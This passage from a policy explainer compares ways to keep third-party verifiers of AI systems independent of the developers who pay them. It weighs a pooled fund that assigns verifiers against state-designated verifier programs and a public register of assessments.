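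4. The administrator assigns a verifier. The company can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The verifier gets its money for completing agreed stages of the work. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The fund would also set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first verifier could veto. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward verifiers for what they found.

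This addresses the problem that rating agencies had. In the example of the five verifiers, it would cut a faulty system's chance of getting a pass to show buyers from 67% back to 20%.

One of the main models for the fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies and charges those companies fees they must pay by law. Its funding is evidence that a compulsory levy can work, but the board isn't a precedent for assigning auditors, because public companies still hire their own. Drug companies' fees to the Food and Drug Administration may be a closer match, because a company that dislikes the agency's decision can't take its drug to another agency.

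A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, and it can't dismiss a board member unless separate trustees agree. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, avoids relying on a single funder by taking money from both the US government and carmakers. It keeps the committees that review its research separate from both.

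The pooled fund needs a law that doesn't exist, and several of the bodies in the plan don't exist either. The fund would also make verifiers more dependent on whoever controls the oversight body. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that this body might sit outside the government, to protect it from political changes and limits on pay. Developers would still hold the models and records, so the fund would work only if the law also gave verifiers a right to see them.

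#### State-designated verifiers

The new state laws are much closer to being put into practice. Under California's and Connecticut's programs, a public agency decides which verifiers qualify. This should keep out incompetent verifiers and give the others a reason to be careful, since they could lose their status. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of any verifier whose independence is compromised.

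However, companies in both programs can choose whether to be assessed, and the laws don't set up a fund that assigns verifiers, so a company could still look for a lenient one. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have audits by auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies, but it doesn't name an authority to designate those auditors. Official status alone is not enough to ensure independence, since the credit rating agencies had it too.

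States could make shopping around harder without setting up a fund. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to record their plans before testing and to produce a public statement after every evaluation. A state could publish both in a register that lists each assessment from the day it begins. If a vendor had ordered five assessments of its claims software and advertised only one, the benefits office would know to ask about the other four.
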